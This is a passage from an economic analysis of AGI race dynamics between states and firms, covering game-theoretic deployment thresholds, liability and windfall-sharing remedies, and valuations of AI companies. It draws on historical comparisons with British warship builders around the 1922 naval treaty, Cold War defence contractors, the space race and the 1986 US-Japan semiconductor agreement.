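*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*q*).

When *V* is between the pre-emption threshold and this break-even threshold, each state would rather lead than follow, even though the leader expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

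For example, let *I* be 10, *q* be 80 per cent and *S* be zero, so that the winner takes everything.

| | *D* = 100 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff when *V* = 25 | −10 | −30 |
| Follower's payoff when *V* = 25 | −20 | −40 |
| Leading beats following when *V* exceeds | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Leader expects a gain when *V* exceeds | 37.5 | 62.5 |

Doubling *D* lowers each state's payoff by another 20, but leading is still better by 10. The suicide region widens because the leader now needs a larger prize to break even.

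If the winner takes everything and safety is uncertain, any positive *D* creates a suicide region. If the follower gets a share, *D* has to exceed *IS* / ((1 − *q*)(1 − 2*S*)) to create one. Tan's proof gives a different condition, which doesn't follow from the two thresholds.

Danger can even speed up deployment if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a state gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 75 per cent, the pre-emption threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25 when *D* is 100, and to zero when *D* is 200. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster could accelerate the race by making states more afraid of each other's systems.

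Tan considers the model consistent with events in 2024 and 2025, when American and Chinese AI development accelerated while experts warned of catastrophe. But governments that thought catastrophe unlikely would have behaved the same way.

### Making the leader pay or share

One remedy is to make the leader liable for damage. The leader would deposit money before deploying and could lose it, while the follower would pay nothing, so this cost would not cancel. With a deposit *L* and no share for the follower, the pre-emption threshold becomes

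(*I* + (1 − *q*)*L*) / *q*.

A planner who counted both states' losses would deploy only when *V* exceeded (*I* + 2(1 − *q*)*D*) / *q*, which is 62.5 when *D* is 100. The pre-emption threshold reaches that level when *L* is twice *D*, or 200. A deposit of 100 would raise the pre-emption threshold only to 37.5. At that value, the leader breaks even before counting its liability and still ignores the other state's losses.

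In Tan's formula, a state loses its deposit only if the AI proves unsafe, but under the rule Tan proposes, it loses the deposit whenever it deploys without a safety certificate. If losing the deposit were certain, a deposit of 40 would raise the threshold as much as one of 200 does in the formula.

Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin and thinks the rule would work better for survivable disasters. The two governments would also need a custodian that both trusted and neither could overrule.

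The other remedy is to share the prize. The follower's share has to be at least

*S* = (1 − *q*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *q*)*D*),

which is 40 per cent when *D* is 100. This share closes the suicide region and also raises the pre-emption threshold to the planner's level. The required share approaches one half as *D* grows, and at one half a state gains nothing by going first.

Tan suggests sharing the prize through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to distribute exceptionally large AI profits. Investors in the winning developer would give up two-fifths of the prize in return for a safer race. Openly released models may already have some of this effect, since they let latecomers benefit from other developers' work.

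### Would the rival deploy anyway?

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys. Waiting then can't prevent a catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe gives no reason to wait. Suppose instead that when one state waits, neither deploys, and both get zero. When *V* is 25 and *D* is 100, deploying loses 10 on average and waiting loses nothing, so the state waits. A larger *D* gives it more reason to wait.

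Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state can preserve the peace by not striking first, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan argues that AGI lacks this protection because a rival is already racing to deploy it.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the rival may accelerate or hold back. The shared cost cancels out only if the rival accelerates, and can deter if the rival holds back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating catastrophic risk could create conditions for cooperation.

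A rival may also stop because it sees the other side stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The danger depends on the more advanced firm and ends once both have stopped, but the firms continue to profit from what they have built. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race has an upper limit, at which either firm can stop knowing that its rival will then prefer to stop too.

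In one example, the race can last at most about 3.5 periods. Doubling the starting hazard lowers the limit to 1.7 periods, so greater danger does deter racing. If the hazard stays at its original level but the firms' market shares become twice as sensitive to who is ahead, the limit rises to 4.7 periods.

This can fail if a firm takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, because the model then has an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. In a simpler version, both firms would prefer to stop at any point if the other did, but each fears that its rival is a type that never stops. When that fear is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Tan treats the rival's deployment as given, which effectively assumes that the rival won't stop.

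Tan's result therefore fits best just before deployment, when neither state has time to see the other stop and then respond. If deployment is years away and inspections work, the models in which danger deters states from racing are more relevant.

### A worked valuation

The earlier formula, value = profit / (required return + hazard − growth), shows how a change from coordinated competition to a hard race might affect the value of an AI company. The inputs below are illustrative.

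| | Coordinated competition | Hard race |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | 10 | 12 |
| Yearly growth | 4% | 5% |
| Required return | 9% | 10% |
| Yearly hazard | 0.5% | 2% |
| Value | 182 | 171 |

In the hard race, the company's profit is a fifth higher, which alone would raise its value from 182 to 218. Faster growth would then raise it to 267. The higher required return brings it back to 218, and the higher hazard reduces it to 171, which is 6 per cent below the initial 182.

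The company is worth the same in both cases if the hard-race hazard is 1.6 per cent. At a hazard of 1 per cent it would be worth 200 in the hard race, and at 3 per cent it would be worth 150. The result is just as sensitive to growth. If profits grew at 4 per cent in both cases, the company would be worth more in the hard race only if the hazard were below 0.6 per cent. The example therefore can't be used to tell whether a hard race is good or bad for investors.

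It also assumes that the race never ends. Suppose the race ended after ten years, and the company's growth, required return and hazard then took their coordinated values. The company would be worth 195 today if it kept its extra profits, and 168 if its profits fell to the level they would have reached under coordinated competition. An investor would therefore need to judge whether the race brought lasting customers or only temporary orders.

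### Why survivors make hard races look better

In this example, investors whose companies survive the hard race earn 12 per cent a year, while the average for all investors, including those who lose everything, is 10 per cent. Under coordinated competition, survivors earn 9.5 per cent and the average is 9 per cent.

If disasters struck companies independently, about 67 per cent would survive twenty years of the hard race and 90 per cent would survive twenty years of coordinated competition. With all income reinvested, $100 would grow as follows.

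| After 20 years | Coordinated competition | Hard race |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | $669 | $1,102 |
| All investors, including total losses | $605 | $739 |

Someone who studied only survivors would find that hard-race investors ended up 65 per cent richer. The true average difference is 22 per cent, and it compensates new investors for taking more risk. People who already owned the company would also have lost 6 per cent when the race began.

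Researchers can correct for ordinary bankruptcies by including failed companies in their data, but not for a catastrophe that would destroy every company at once, because any long record of share prices comes from a market that survived. High returns during past rivalries may therefore partly compensate investors for the risk of disasters that didn't happen.

### An exporter, a defence contractor and a Chinese chip maker

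A hard race would affect different companies in different ways. Suppose three companies each start with the coordinated inputs above and a value of 182, and a hard race changes their inputs as follows.

| Company | Profit | Growth | Required return | Hazard | Value in a hard race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chip exporter | 8 | 5% | 10% | 2% | 114 |
| American defence contractor | 13 | 5% | 9% | 2% | 217 |
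| Chinese chip maker | 14 | 6% | 12% | 3% | 156 |

The exporter loses its Chinese customers, and with them a fifth of its profit, though demand at home still speeds up its growth. Even with no hazard, it would be worth only 160. With the 2 per cent hazard, its profits would have to grow by 7.6 per cent a year for it to be worth 182 again. The loss of a fifth is an assumption, but statistical studies have measured how much export controls cost actual suppliers.

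The defence contractor gains government orders. Its required return stays at 9 per cent because its profits tend to rise when political tension hurts other companies, so its shares serve as a hedge. The race benefits the contractor's owners as long as the hazard stays below about 3.2 per cent. They would lose if the two governments later reached an agreement and the orders stopped.

The Chinese chip maker gains customers who can no longer buy American chips, but it may lose access to foreign chip-making machines. In the example, its profit rises by 40 per cent but its value still falls, because investors demand a higher return and face a greater chance of total loss. Its value depends heavily on whether it can replace those machines. At 4 per cent growth it would be worth 127, and at 8 per cent it would be worth 200. No company can grow at 8 per cent for ever, so investors who paid 200 would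 be relying on it to grow even faster for several years before slowing.

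## Warship builders before and after the 1922 naval treaty

The defence contractor in the example above gains from a hard race and would lose orders if the two governments reached an agreement. British warship builders experienced both a race and an agreement. Their orders multiplied during Britain's naval race with Germany, almost vanished around the time of the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, and returned in the late 1930s as the treaty limits expired.

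Britain's naval race with Germany ended in war and Germany's defeat, and the 1922 treaty stopped a different race early, between Britain, the United States and Japan. The builders' history is therefore an imperfect test of what happens when agreed limits replace a hard race. But many of their accounts survive, so historians can compare what the builders earned before and after the treaty.

### Orders grew faster than profits

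The Naval Defence Act of 1889 began a long expansion of the Royal Navy. Britain aimed to match the combined strength of any two other navies. The state-owned Royal Dockyards couldn't build enough ships, so the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, bought many from private yards.

By the end of 1908 Germany was starting four dreadnoughts a year. These large, fast battleships had made older types obsolete. The British Admiralty asked for six in 1909–10, the opposition demanded eight, and the cabinet at first agreed to only four. Britain eventually built eight, then ordered twenty more over the next four years. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis (2011), in *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex*, report that British funding for new warships rose from £8.5 million in 1908–09 to £16.1 million in 1913–14. German funding rose from £7.8 million to £11.0 million.

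Many writers have claimed that warship contracts were unusually profitable, though Arnold (2001), in *Riches beyond the dreams of avarice?*, notes that they offered very little evidence. Peebles (1986), in *Warshipbuilding on the Clyde, 1889-1939*, examined the accounts of yards on the Clyde, the Scottish river where firms won almost 45 per cent of the warship tonnage that the Admiralty put out to contract between 1889 and 1914. For each ship, he calculated how much of the price remained after the yard had paid for materials and labour, a margin that had to cover overheads as well as profit.

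The first figure in each cell is the percentage margin on naval orders, and the second is the margin on merchant ships, both rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Peacetime orders taken in | Clydebank | Fairfield | Scott's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1903 | 30 / 14 | 29 / 16 | 28 / 17 |
| 1904–1908 | 23 / 14 | 21 / 15 | 19 / 12 |
| 1909–1914 | 16 / 4 | 14 / 10 | 11 / 11 |
| 1919–1923 | none / 17 | none / 22 | none / 22 |
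| 1924–1928 | 15 / 4 | 21 / 6 | 14 / 9 |
| 1929–1933 | 17 / 10 | 20 / 10 | 25 / 12 |
| 1934–1936 | 23 / 2 | 28 / 14 | 26 / 8 |

Naval work almost always paid better than merchant work. But naval margins roughly halved from the first period to 1909–14, when the race with Germany was at its height. Wages and material costs were rising, and the yards had built more capacity than they could fill profitably. Clydebank and Fairfield each earned over £90,000 less on a battlecruiser, a fast and heavily armed warship, than they had on one about four years earlier. Fairfield paid its ordinary shareholders no dividend for the three years before the war.

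Vickers and Armstrong Whitworth, shipbuilders that had long shared the heavy naval gun business between them, did much better. Between 1908 and 1913 Vickers' net profits trebled and Armstrong's doubled, according to Lloyd-Jones and Lewis. Three rivals had set up the Coventry Ordnance Works in 1905 to break into the market. The new company lost about £391,000 from 1908 to 1911. Its largest loss came in 1911, even though government orders by then kept its works almost fully busy. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis blame inefficient production.

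Another firm, the London & Glasgow, spent £117,631 in two years on facilities for building dreadnoughts and never won an order for one. In February 1912 its directors advised shareholders to accept a takeover. An investor who correctly predicted the naval race could still have lost money by choosing the wrong supplier.

### What the treaty stopped

After the First World War, the United States and Japan were building modern battle fleets, and Britain intended to keep its navy equal to any other. In October 1921 the Admiralty ordered four battlecruisers, three of them from Clyde yards, and builders expected many more orders. The government halted the work in November, soon after the Washington conference opened and about three months before the powers signed the treaty. The contracts would have employed some 18,000 men on Clydeside.

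The treaty covered capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It gave Britain parity with the United States and a margin over Japan, and required Britain to cancel the four new ships. Britain could build only two battleships over the next ten years, each no more than 35,000 tons. Armstrong Whitworth and Cammell Laird built them, both at a loss. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936.

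The value of the Admiralty's warship construction work fell 94 per cent in 1922–23, from £11.8 million to £0.7 million. Peebles gives the tonnage that Clyde yards had in hand for the Admiralty at the end of each year.

| End of year | Admiralty warships in Clyde yards (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1908 | about 1,300 |
| 1913 | about 167,000 |
| 1923 | none |
| 1927 | 52,555 |
| 1932 | 1,375 |
| 1938 | 164,911 |

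### What would have happened without it

Much of the fall in naval orders began before the Washington conference. After the armistice, the Admiralty cancelled 43 orders for conventional warships on the Clyde, and in 1920 private British yards launched only 18,000 tons of warships. At first the builders were glad to lose the work. In January 1919 Fairfield's board complained that unfinished warships were delaying the start of merchant ships, which owners urgently wanted to replace their wartime losses.

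That merchant boom also ended before the conference. The price of a new 7,500-ton cargo steamer fell from £258,750 in March 1920 to £82,500 a year later. Yarrow's, a destroyer specialist on the Clyde, had closed its yard by the autumn of 1921. When merchant orders collapsed again in the early 1930s, yards that had never built warships closed for years too, so the treaty can't explain all the idle berths.

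The government was also short of money. In August 1919 the cabinet told the armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years. In December 1921 a committee on public spending criticised the navy's plans as too expensive given Britain's finances. The treaty did not limit the number of destroyers or of cruisers up to 10,000 tons. Yet in the 1920s the Clyde yards received orders for only seven destroyers and five large cruisers, two of them for Australia. Tight budgets and the lack of an obvious enemy explain the shortage of orders better than the treaty does.

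Armstrong Whitworth's collapse had a separate cause, its heavy losses on a paper mill in Newfoundland. In 1927, with help from the Bank of England, it merged its arms and shipbuilding business with that of Vickers, which took two-thirds of the shares in the new company, Vickers-Armstrong. The shortage of naval work may have made Armstrong less able to absorb the losses, but correctly predicting the treaty would not have helped an investor avoid them.

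The treaty itself therefore mainly affected capital ships and their heavy guns and armour. Even this effect is hard to measure. Ministers had approved money for new capital ships partly because they thought delay would weaken Britain in arms talks with the United States, so the orders of October 1921 were to some extent a bargaining position. Peebles thinks that without the treaty Britain would have had to start replacing its ageing battle fleet, but nobody can say how many ships it would have paid for.

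### Plant with only one use

Firms that made armour plate, heavy guns and gun mountings suffered most directly, because merchant shipowners didn't need these products. In November 1923 the Admiralty agreed to subsidise the armour makers, but with only enough money to maintain three of them. The Coventry Ordnance Works closed in 1925.

Shipyards had more options because they could build ocean liners, which, like warships, needed powerful engines and skilled finishing. Liners ordered around the end of the war kept several yards profitable until the mid-1920s, but few similar orders followed. Clydebank's management concluded in 1923 that the yard couldn't compete for ordinary cargo ships, because it couldn't do cheap, rough work in the same shops and keep the standards that liners and warships required. In 1923–24, Fairfield's contracts covered only 44 per cent of its overheads.

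Profit margins on the remaining naval orders held up well. In 1924–28 they were higher at Fairfield and Scott's than in 1909–14, and almost unchanged at Clydebank. Even so, the yards were in trouble because they had too few naval orders to pay for their plant.

William Beardmore & Co. tried to find other uses for the huge naval yard it had built at Dalmuir, near Glasgow. It made locomotives, diesel engines and tankers, but the shipyard still lost £545,598 in the four years to December 1927, before depreciation and head-office charges. In 1930 Beardmore sold Dalmuir for closure at £209,000. That was less than a quarter of the 1914 book value of the yard's fixed assets, £937,281, despite later spending on the site. The table of margins omits Dalmuir and covers three yards that survived, so it makes warship building look safer than it was.

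Most AI hardware is less specialised than warship builders' equipment, which is one of several reasons to be careful with arms-race comparisons. A company that can no longer use its chips to train a more capable model may still use them to serve paying customers, but this protects the company only if those customers need the extra capacity. A data centre built for one very large training run could lose much of its value under an agreement that limited such runs, even if all its chips still worked.

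### One buyer and a secret ring of sellers

Clyde yards other than Yarrow's won few foreign warship orders, so most depended on the Admiralty. A dominant buyer can encourage suppliers to expand and then stop ordering. Vickers complained that it had enlarged its works during the South African War of 1899–1902 but then received almost no government orders. When naval demand weakened between 1906 and 1909, the Admiralty gave six of its eight new capital ships to its own dockyards.

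But the Admiralty couldn't let all its suppliers fail if it might need them again. It defended one battleship in the 1908–09 programme by arguing that armour and gun-mounting works would otherwise stand idle just before a large programme began. In 1929 it moved two destroyer contracts from Beardmore, which had offered a better price, to a yard on the Tyne, where unemployment was higher. Suppliers could hope for some protection, but they couldn't be sure which of them would get it.

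In February 1926, fifteen firms met at the Hotel Cecil in London and formed a committee to share out the remaining work. They drew lots for places in a rota for destroyer orders and agreed on prices that included a small profit. The members used code names and kept the arrangement secret from the rest of the industry. Peebles finds that the Admiralty helped draw up a rota that November and thinks it tacitly approved of the later committee. Historians still disagree about how much officials knew about the price-fixing.

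The ring, later known as the Warship Group, did not make its members rich at first. Clydebank lost £9,537 on two destroyers ordered in 1928, and Beardmore set aside £35,252 for losses on two submarines. In *Planning and Profits*, Miller (2015) describes the group in these years as defensive, but argues that by the 1930s it had become "one of the most sophisticated profiteering groups of its day".

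The industry also paid to remove capacity. In 1930 it set up National Shipbuilders Security, with help from the Bank of England, to buy redundant yards, dismantle them and resell the land on condition that nobody built ships there again. The company bought Dalmuir first, and in 1934 it bought the Palmers yards on the Tyne, including the one at Jarrow, where unemployment among insured workers reached 73 per cent. By 1938 it had removed about a third of Britain's shipbuilding capacity, mostly in merchant yards. Many of the yards it bought would probably have failed anyway, but the land restrictions stopped them from reopening when demand recovered.

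### When the limits expired

Germany left the League of Nations and the Geneva disarmament conference in October 1933, and in March 1935 the British government announced that it would spend more on defence. Britain kept to the naval treaties until they expired, so it laid down no new battleships until January 1937. Its programmes for 1936–37 and 1937–38 provided for five battleships. Private yards started 49 warships in 1937 alone.

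Orders had also surged in 1909–14, but this time naval margins rose, reaching 23 to 28 per cent on orders taken in 1934–36, compared with 11 to 16 per cent during the race with Germany. Costs were increasing in both periods. The main difference was that the surviving yards in the 1930s had fewer competitors and agreed on their prices. Nine tenders for one class of cruiser in 1938 differed by no more than £18,475. At Denny's, a smaller Clyde yard, the margin on destroyers rose from 7.9 per cent for ships completed in 1934 to 31.5 per cent for those completed in 1939.

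The Admiralty checked private tenders against the cost of building in its own dockyards. This was a poor test, because the government published its dockyard costs, which were much higher than private firms' costs. A private firm could submit a reasonable-looking bid just below the dockyard figure and still make a large profit. Its overheads per ship also fell as it won more orders.

In 1941 the Admiralty began to investigate what 32 ships, mostly ordered between 1936 and 1939, had cost to build. The builders' median profit rate was 28 per cent, but they had earned 42 per cent on one battleship and more than 70 per cent on some submarines. The firms agreed to give up claims worth £2.25 million on 169 warships, though they had already paid out much of the profit in dividends. The Admiralty stopped asking for tenders and began paying the builders' verified costs plus an agreed profit, later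 around 7.5 per cent. A supplier that profits from a government's urgent need may therefore earn high returns only until the government checks its costs.

Owners could benefit from rearmament only if they kept their yards open through the pause. If an owner in 1922 required a return of 10 per cent a year, £100 of profit expected in ten years was worth about £39. Extending the pause to fifteen years cut the 1922 value of that £100 to about £24. A 3 per cent chance each year of permanent closure would reduce it further, to about £15, before subtracting upkeep. An agreement with an end date can therefore leave idle plant with some value, but a single extension removes much of it.

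Fairfield almost failed in 1935, when a shipping line that owed it money collapsed and it could not meet the £145,000 of bills that came back to it. The shipbuilder Sir James Lithgow and his brother took control and paid the bills. Lithgow chaired National Shipbuilders Security and was one of the industrialists who advised the government on its secret plans for wartime supply. As an adviser, he had access to a warning in January 1935 that Britain might have too few berths in a war. Peebles doubts that the brothers would have rescued Fairfield without the prospect of rearmament. By June 1939 the company had £506,000 in cash. Its preference shareholders, who are entitled to dividends before ordinary shareholders, did not receive the last of five years of missed dividends until that year.

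The yards did not expect the boom to last, and they used much of their profit to build up cash. Clydebank, Fairfield and Scott's together spent less on new plant and machinery in 1929–39 than in 1904–14, although prices were much higher. Britain was also short of armour, guns and gun mountings because works had closed during the pause. In 1938 the Admiralty extended the time allowed for building a destroyer from 27 months to 30, as long as a battleship had taken 25 years earlier.

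## Cold War weapons, the space programme and the 1980s chip dispute

The Clyde yards' accounts record what the builders earned on each ship but give only a partial picture of what shareholders earned. After 1945 the largest American weapons makers were publicly traded, so economists could measure what investors received during four decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union.

### What Cold War contractors paid their shareholders

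George Stigler and Claire Friedland made the first such comparison in 1971. They compared shareholders' returns (each year's dividends plus the change in share price) from the companies with the most defence contracts with the returns from all companies on the New York Stock Exchange. From 1948 to 1961 the contractors beat the market by a large margin. From 1958 to 1968 the result depended on whether the contractors were chosen by their rank at the start or the end of the period. Those that ranked high at the start, the only ranking an investor could have known in 1958, did worse than the market, while those that ranked high at the end did better.

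Economists later repeated the comparison for 1970 to 1989, using the fifty largest contractors and the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They also calculated each company's return on investment, which is its after-tax profit as a percentage of the long-term capital in its accounts. Each cell shows the contractors' figure first and the index's second, in per cent a year.

| Period and list of contractors | Return on investment | Return to shareholders |
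|---|---|---|
| 1970s, largest in 1969 | 7.7 / 8.2 | 12.6 / 7.3 |
| 1970s, largest in 1979 | 8.5 / 8.2 | 14.6 / 7.3 |
| 1980s, largest in 1979 | 9.2 / 7.7 | 17.9 / 17.7 |
| 1980s, largest in 1989 | 10.2 / 7.7 | 16.3 / 17.7 |

In the 1970s, contractors on the 1969 list earned slightly less on their capital than other large companies, yet their shareholders earned five percentage points a year more. In the 1980s, orders surged under President Reagan's military build-up and the contractors earned clearly more on their capital, but their shareholders did about as well as the market.

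The likely reason is that share returns depend on how profits compare with what buyers expected. Investors probably expected little from contractors as the Vietnam War wound down, and by 1980 share prices may already have reflected the coming build-up. Someone who bought these shares at the end of 1979, correctly expecting the arms race to intensify, would have earned only the market return.

The gap in the 1970s may also be smaller than it looks, because the contractors' average counts every company equally while the index gives more weight to the largest.

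Extra risk could explain the higher returns over the whole period. The contractors' shares moved about 1.25 times as much as the market, but with only twenty years of data this ratio was not significantly different from 1. It also leaves out the risk that a government cancels a programme, which can happen in good economic years as well as bad ones. Investors either wanted higher returns for this kind of risk or undervalued contractors for a very long time. The whole record also comes from a rivalry that never led to nuclear war.

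The companies that depended most on military orders did not give their shareholders the highest returns. A curve fitted to 39 contractors, with one extreme case left out, gives a yearly return of about 13 per cent for a company with almost no defence sales, 20 per cent for one with 43 per cent of its sales in defence, and 12 per cent for the aircraft maker Grumman, where defence made up 87 per cent of sales. The curve explains only a fifth of the variation in returns between companies.

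How high contractors' profits look also depends on whether they are measured against sales or capital. *Defense Industry Profit Study*, a 1971 report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, covered 74 large contractors. In 1966–69 these contractors made 4.3 per cent on defence sales and 9.9 per cent on comparable commercial sales. The gap narrowed when the GAO measured profit against capital. Its own audit of individual contracts found a return on total capital of 28.3 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent in the wider survey. Government-owned plant helps to explain such differences, because contractors used it without counting it among their assets.

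*The Relation between Cost Shifting and Segment Profitability in the Defense-Contracting Industry* confirms that contractors made abnormally high profits on government work in 1984–89. Critics had suspected them of charging the government for overheads from their commercial business, but the study found no evidence that this explained the profits. Competition for contracts was relatively weak in those years.

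### The 1972 missile limits and the end of the Cold War

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, one near its capital and one near a field of its own missiles. The United States was building two sites near missile fields, in North Dakota and Montana, under its Safeguard programme. The Secretary of Defense suspended work in Montana the day after the signing, according to *Safeguard Montana Complex*.

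Malmstrom Air Force Base's *SAFEGUARD ABM Program in North Central Montana* (2025) reports that an army engineer had told people in the small town of Conrad that it would double in size within three or four years. Instead, thousands of workers in the region lost their jobs, and the government spent millions of dollars to stabilise the local economy. The Army put the "lost effort" across the whole Safeguard programme at $481 million.

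The treaty clearly ended the Montana project, but its other effects are less certain. The U.S. Army's *SALT agreements signed* describes the treaty as reducing a plan for twelve sites to one. But the National Security Archive notes that Congress had little interest in funding a site near Washington, which the treaty allowed. For the 1974 budget year, the Army asked for $572 million for missile defence and Congress gave it $450 million, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1974* (1978). *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC* recounts that by early 1975 Congress was moving to close the North Dakota site too, although the treaty permitted it and it was already paid for. Congress would probably have refused to fund many of the twelve sites even without the treaty. As with the 1922 naval treaty, an investor who blamed the agreement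 for every missing order would have overestimated its effect.

The contractors' returns in the 1970s show no obvious damage from the treaty. But an average of fifty companies, most of which made many other products, could easily hide losses at the few that built missile defences.

After the Cold War, military budgets fell mainly because the Soviet threat had disappeared, and no treaty capped total spending. Gribbin, Qian and Zhong found in *The Effect of Product Demand Decline on Investments in Innovations* that defence companies spent less on research relative to their size when demand was low. Profits held up better. *The excessive profits of defense contractors* found that contractors earned more than similar companies in their industries, and by a larger margin after 1992, when many of them merged. British warship builders also earned more per order in the 1930s, after their industry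 had shrunk.

Shapiro, Switzer and Mastroianni found in *War And Peace* that defence shares tended to rise on news of war and fall on news of peace, after allowing for wider market movements. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, companies that spent heavily on research and had few competitors gained more, while those with above-average spending on plant and equipment gained less.

The SAFE Finance Blog reports that arms makers' shares rose abnormally after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the same companies' shares showed no significant reaction to the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. The blog attributes the difference to the invasion's effect on public policy. Investors in AI suppliers might likewise do better to watch for changes in budgets and trade rules than for signs of general hostility.

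### Military research and the wider economy

A race could also help companies that receive no government orders if public research leads private companies to do more of their own, but it could hurt them if the government hires the engineers they need.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, tested whether publicly funded research increases private research, using data on industries in wealthy countries and on individual French companies. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would bias a direct comparison between industries. The researchers therefore predicted each industry's defence research funding from changes in total defence research funding, which depend more on politics and security than on any one industry's prospects. They found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 per cent rise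 in privately funded research in the same industry or company. Private research in the same industry abroad also rose, so a country does not keep all the benefits of its military research.

Pallante, Russo and Roventini found a smaller effect in a study of American states from 1968 to 2017. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021), they estimated that a 1 per cent rise in military research funding increased privately financed research by 0.11 to 0.14 per cent. Both studies suggest that military research increases private research, but their estimates differ by a factor of about four.

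The space race gives a less encouraging result. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) asked whether NASA contracts made local manufacturing grow. NASA chose companies that already had useful skills and might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies a space programme needed, then searched for them in American patents from before 1958. This showed which industries and counties had relevant skills before anyone expected a space race. They followed these industries and counties, and others without such skills, from 1947 to 1992.

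The industries with space skills grew by about 35 to 50 per cent more than the others in employment, output and capital. But neighbouring counties and other industries in the same county had no measurable gains, and the contractors grew without becoming much more productive. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says the programme mostly combined existing ideas and developed them faster.

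The 30-cent figure is uncertain. An earlier version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) put it at $1.60. Both versions concluded that space spending did no more for the economy than ordinary public spending, and found no sign of new technology spreading to nearby firms. Their method would miss benefits that spread across the whole country or outside manufacturing. For example, military and space orders helped to finance the early American chip industry, whose products eventually reached almost every business.

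Winning the race to the Moon also left NASA's suppliers with less work. The agency's contractors employed 30,500 people in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, but by 1988 NASA and its contractors together employed about 52,000. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4 per cent in 1966, fell to 1.9 per cent in 1970, the year after the first Moon landing, and stayed at 1 per cent or less from 1975.

### The 1986 chip agreement between the United States and Japan

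The United States and Japan were military allies in the 1980s but fierce competitors in DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the American share of the DRAM market fell from 70 to 20 per cent between 1978 and 1986. In the slump of 1985, every American company that sold DRAMs to other firms left the business except Texas Instruments and Micron. American chip makers accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. The two governments reached an agreement at the end of July 1986, when heavy import duties were about to become final.

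The chip agreement between Japan and the United States appears in *Arrangement ... Concerning Trade in Semiconductor Products* (1986), a document from GATT, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization. Japan promised to monitor the cost and price of chips its companies exported and to prevent sales in the United States below a fair value, which the American government then calculated for each company every quarter. Japan also agreed to encourage its companies to buy foreign chips. A secret letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. Both governments said they intended to avoid policies leading to "inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity". They agreed to meet at least three times a year at first, and to hold emergency talks within 14 days if either asked.

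This was coordinated competition, with shared rules and a regular process for disputes, although Japan accepted it under threat of penalties. It soon had problems. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, explains that Japan's trade ministry had no legal power to make companies cut output. Chips stayed cheap in other Asian countries, and traders reportedly flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 made each trip worth more than $40,000.

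In March 1987 the CIA lured salesmen from Japan's Oki Electric into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the minimum price. American officials then showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. In April, President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million of Japanese goods. Japanese companies began to follow their ministry's instructions more closely, and by November the United States had withdrawn the tariffs that concerned dumping.

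Memory prices normally fall quickly after a new chip appears, but the price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. A boom in computer sales contributed to the rise, as did the Japanese production cuts, which had also discouraged companies from adding capacity.

Japanese producers reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 on the next generation of DRAMs alone. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, notes that Japanese companies accounted for about 90 per cent of the memory makers who benefited from the price floor. Park (2009), in *An empirical evaluation of the 1986 Semiconductor Trade Arrangement*, finds that their margins on these newer chips were far higher than if companies had priced to gain production experience, as chip makers usually do. Among American producers, DRAMs reportedly brought in as much as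 60 per cent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years. American chip makers' shares also had significant positive abnormal returns on several of the main announcement dates in 1986 and 1987.

Computer makers paid for these gains. Irwin cites a rough estimate that American chip makers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million, while American buyers lost $1.2 billion. The price floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for chips than their American competitors. In 1989 IBM, Tandem and Hewlett-Packard set up a group to oppose the price rules. The two governments dropped those rules from the new agreement in 1991 but kept the target for market access. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5 per cent in mid-1986 to 20.2 per cent at the end of 1992.

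High prices did not bring American companies back into the DRAM market. A joint venture called U.S. Memories collapsed in January 1990 because too few computer makers would invest or promise to buy its chips. South Korean companies, including Samsung, did enter the market, since the agreement did not cover them. Irwin attributes the later recovery of the American industry mostly to its move into microprocessors and specialised chips, which had little to do with the agreement.

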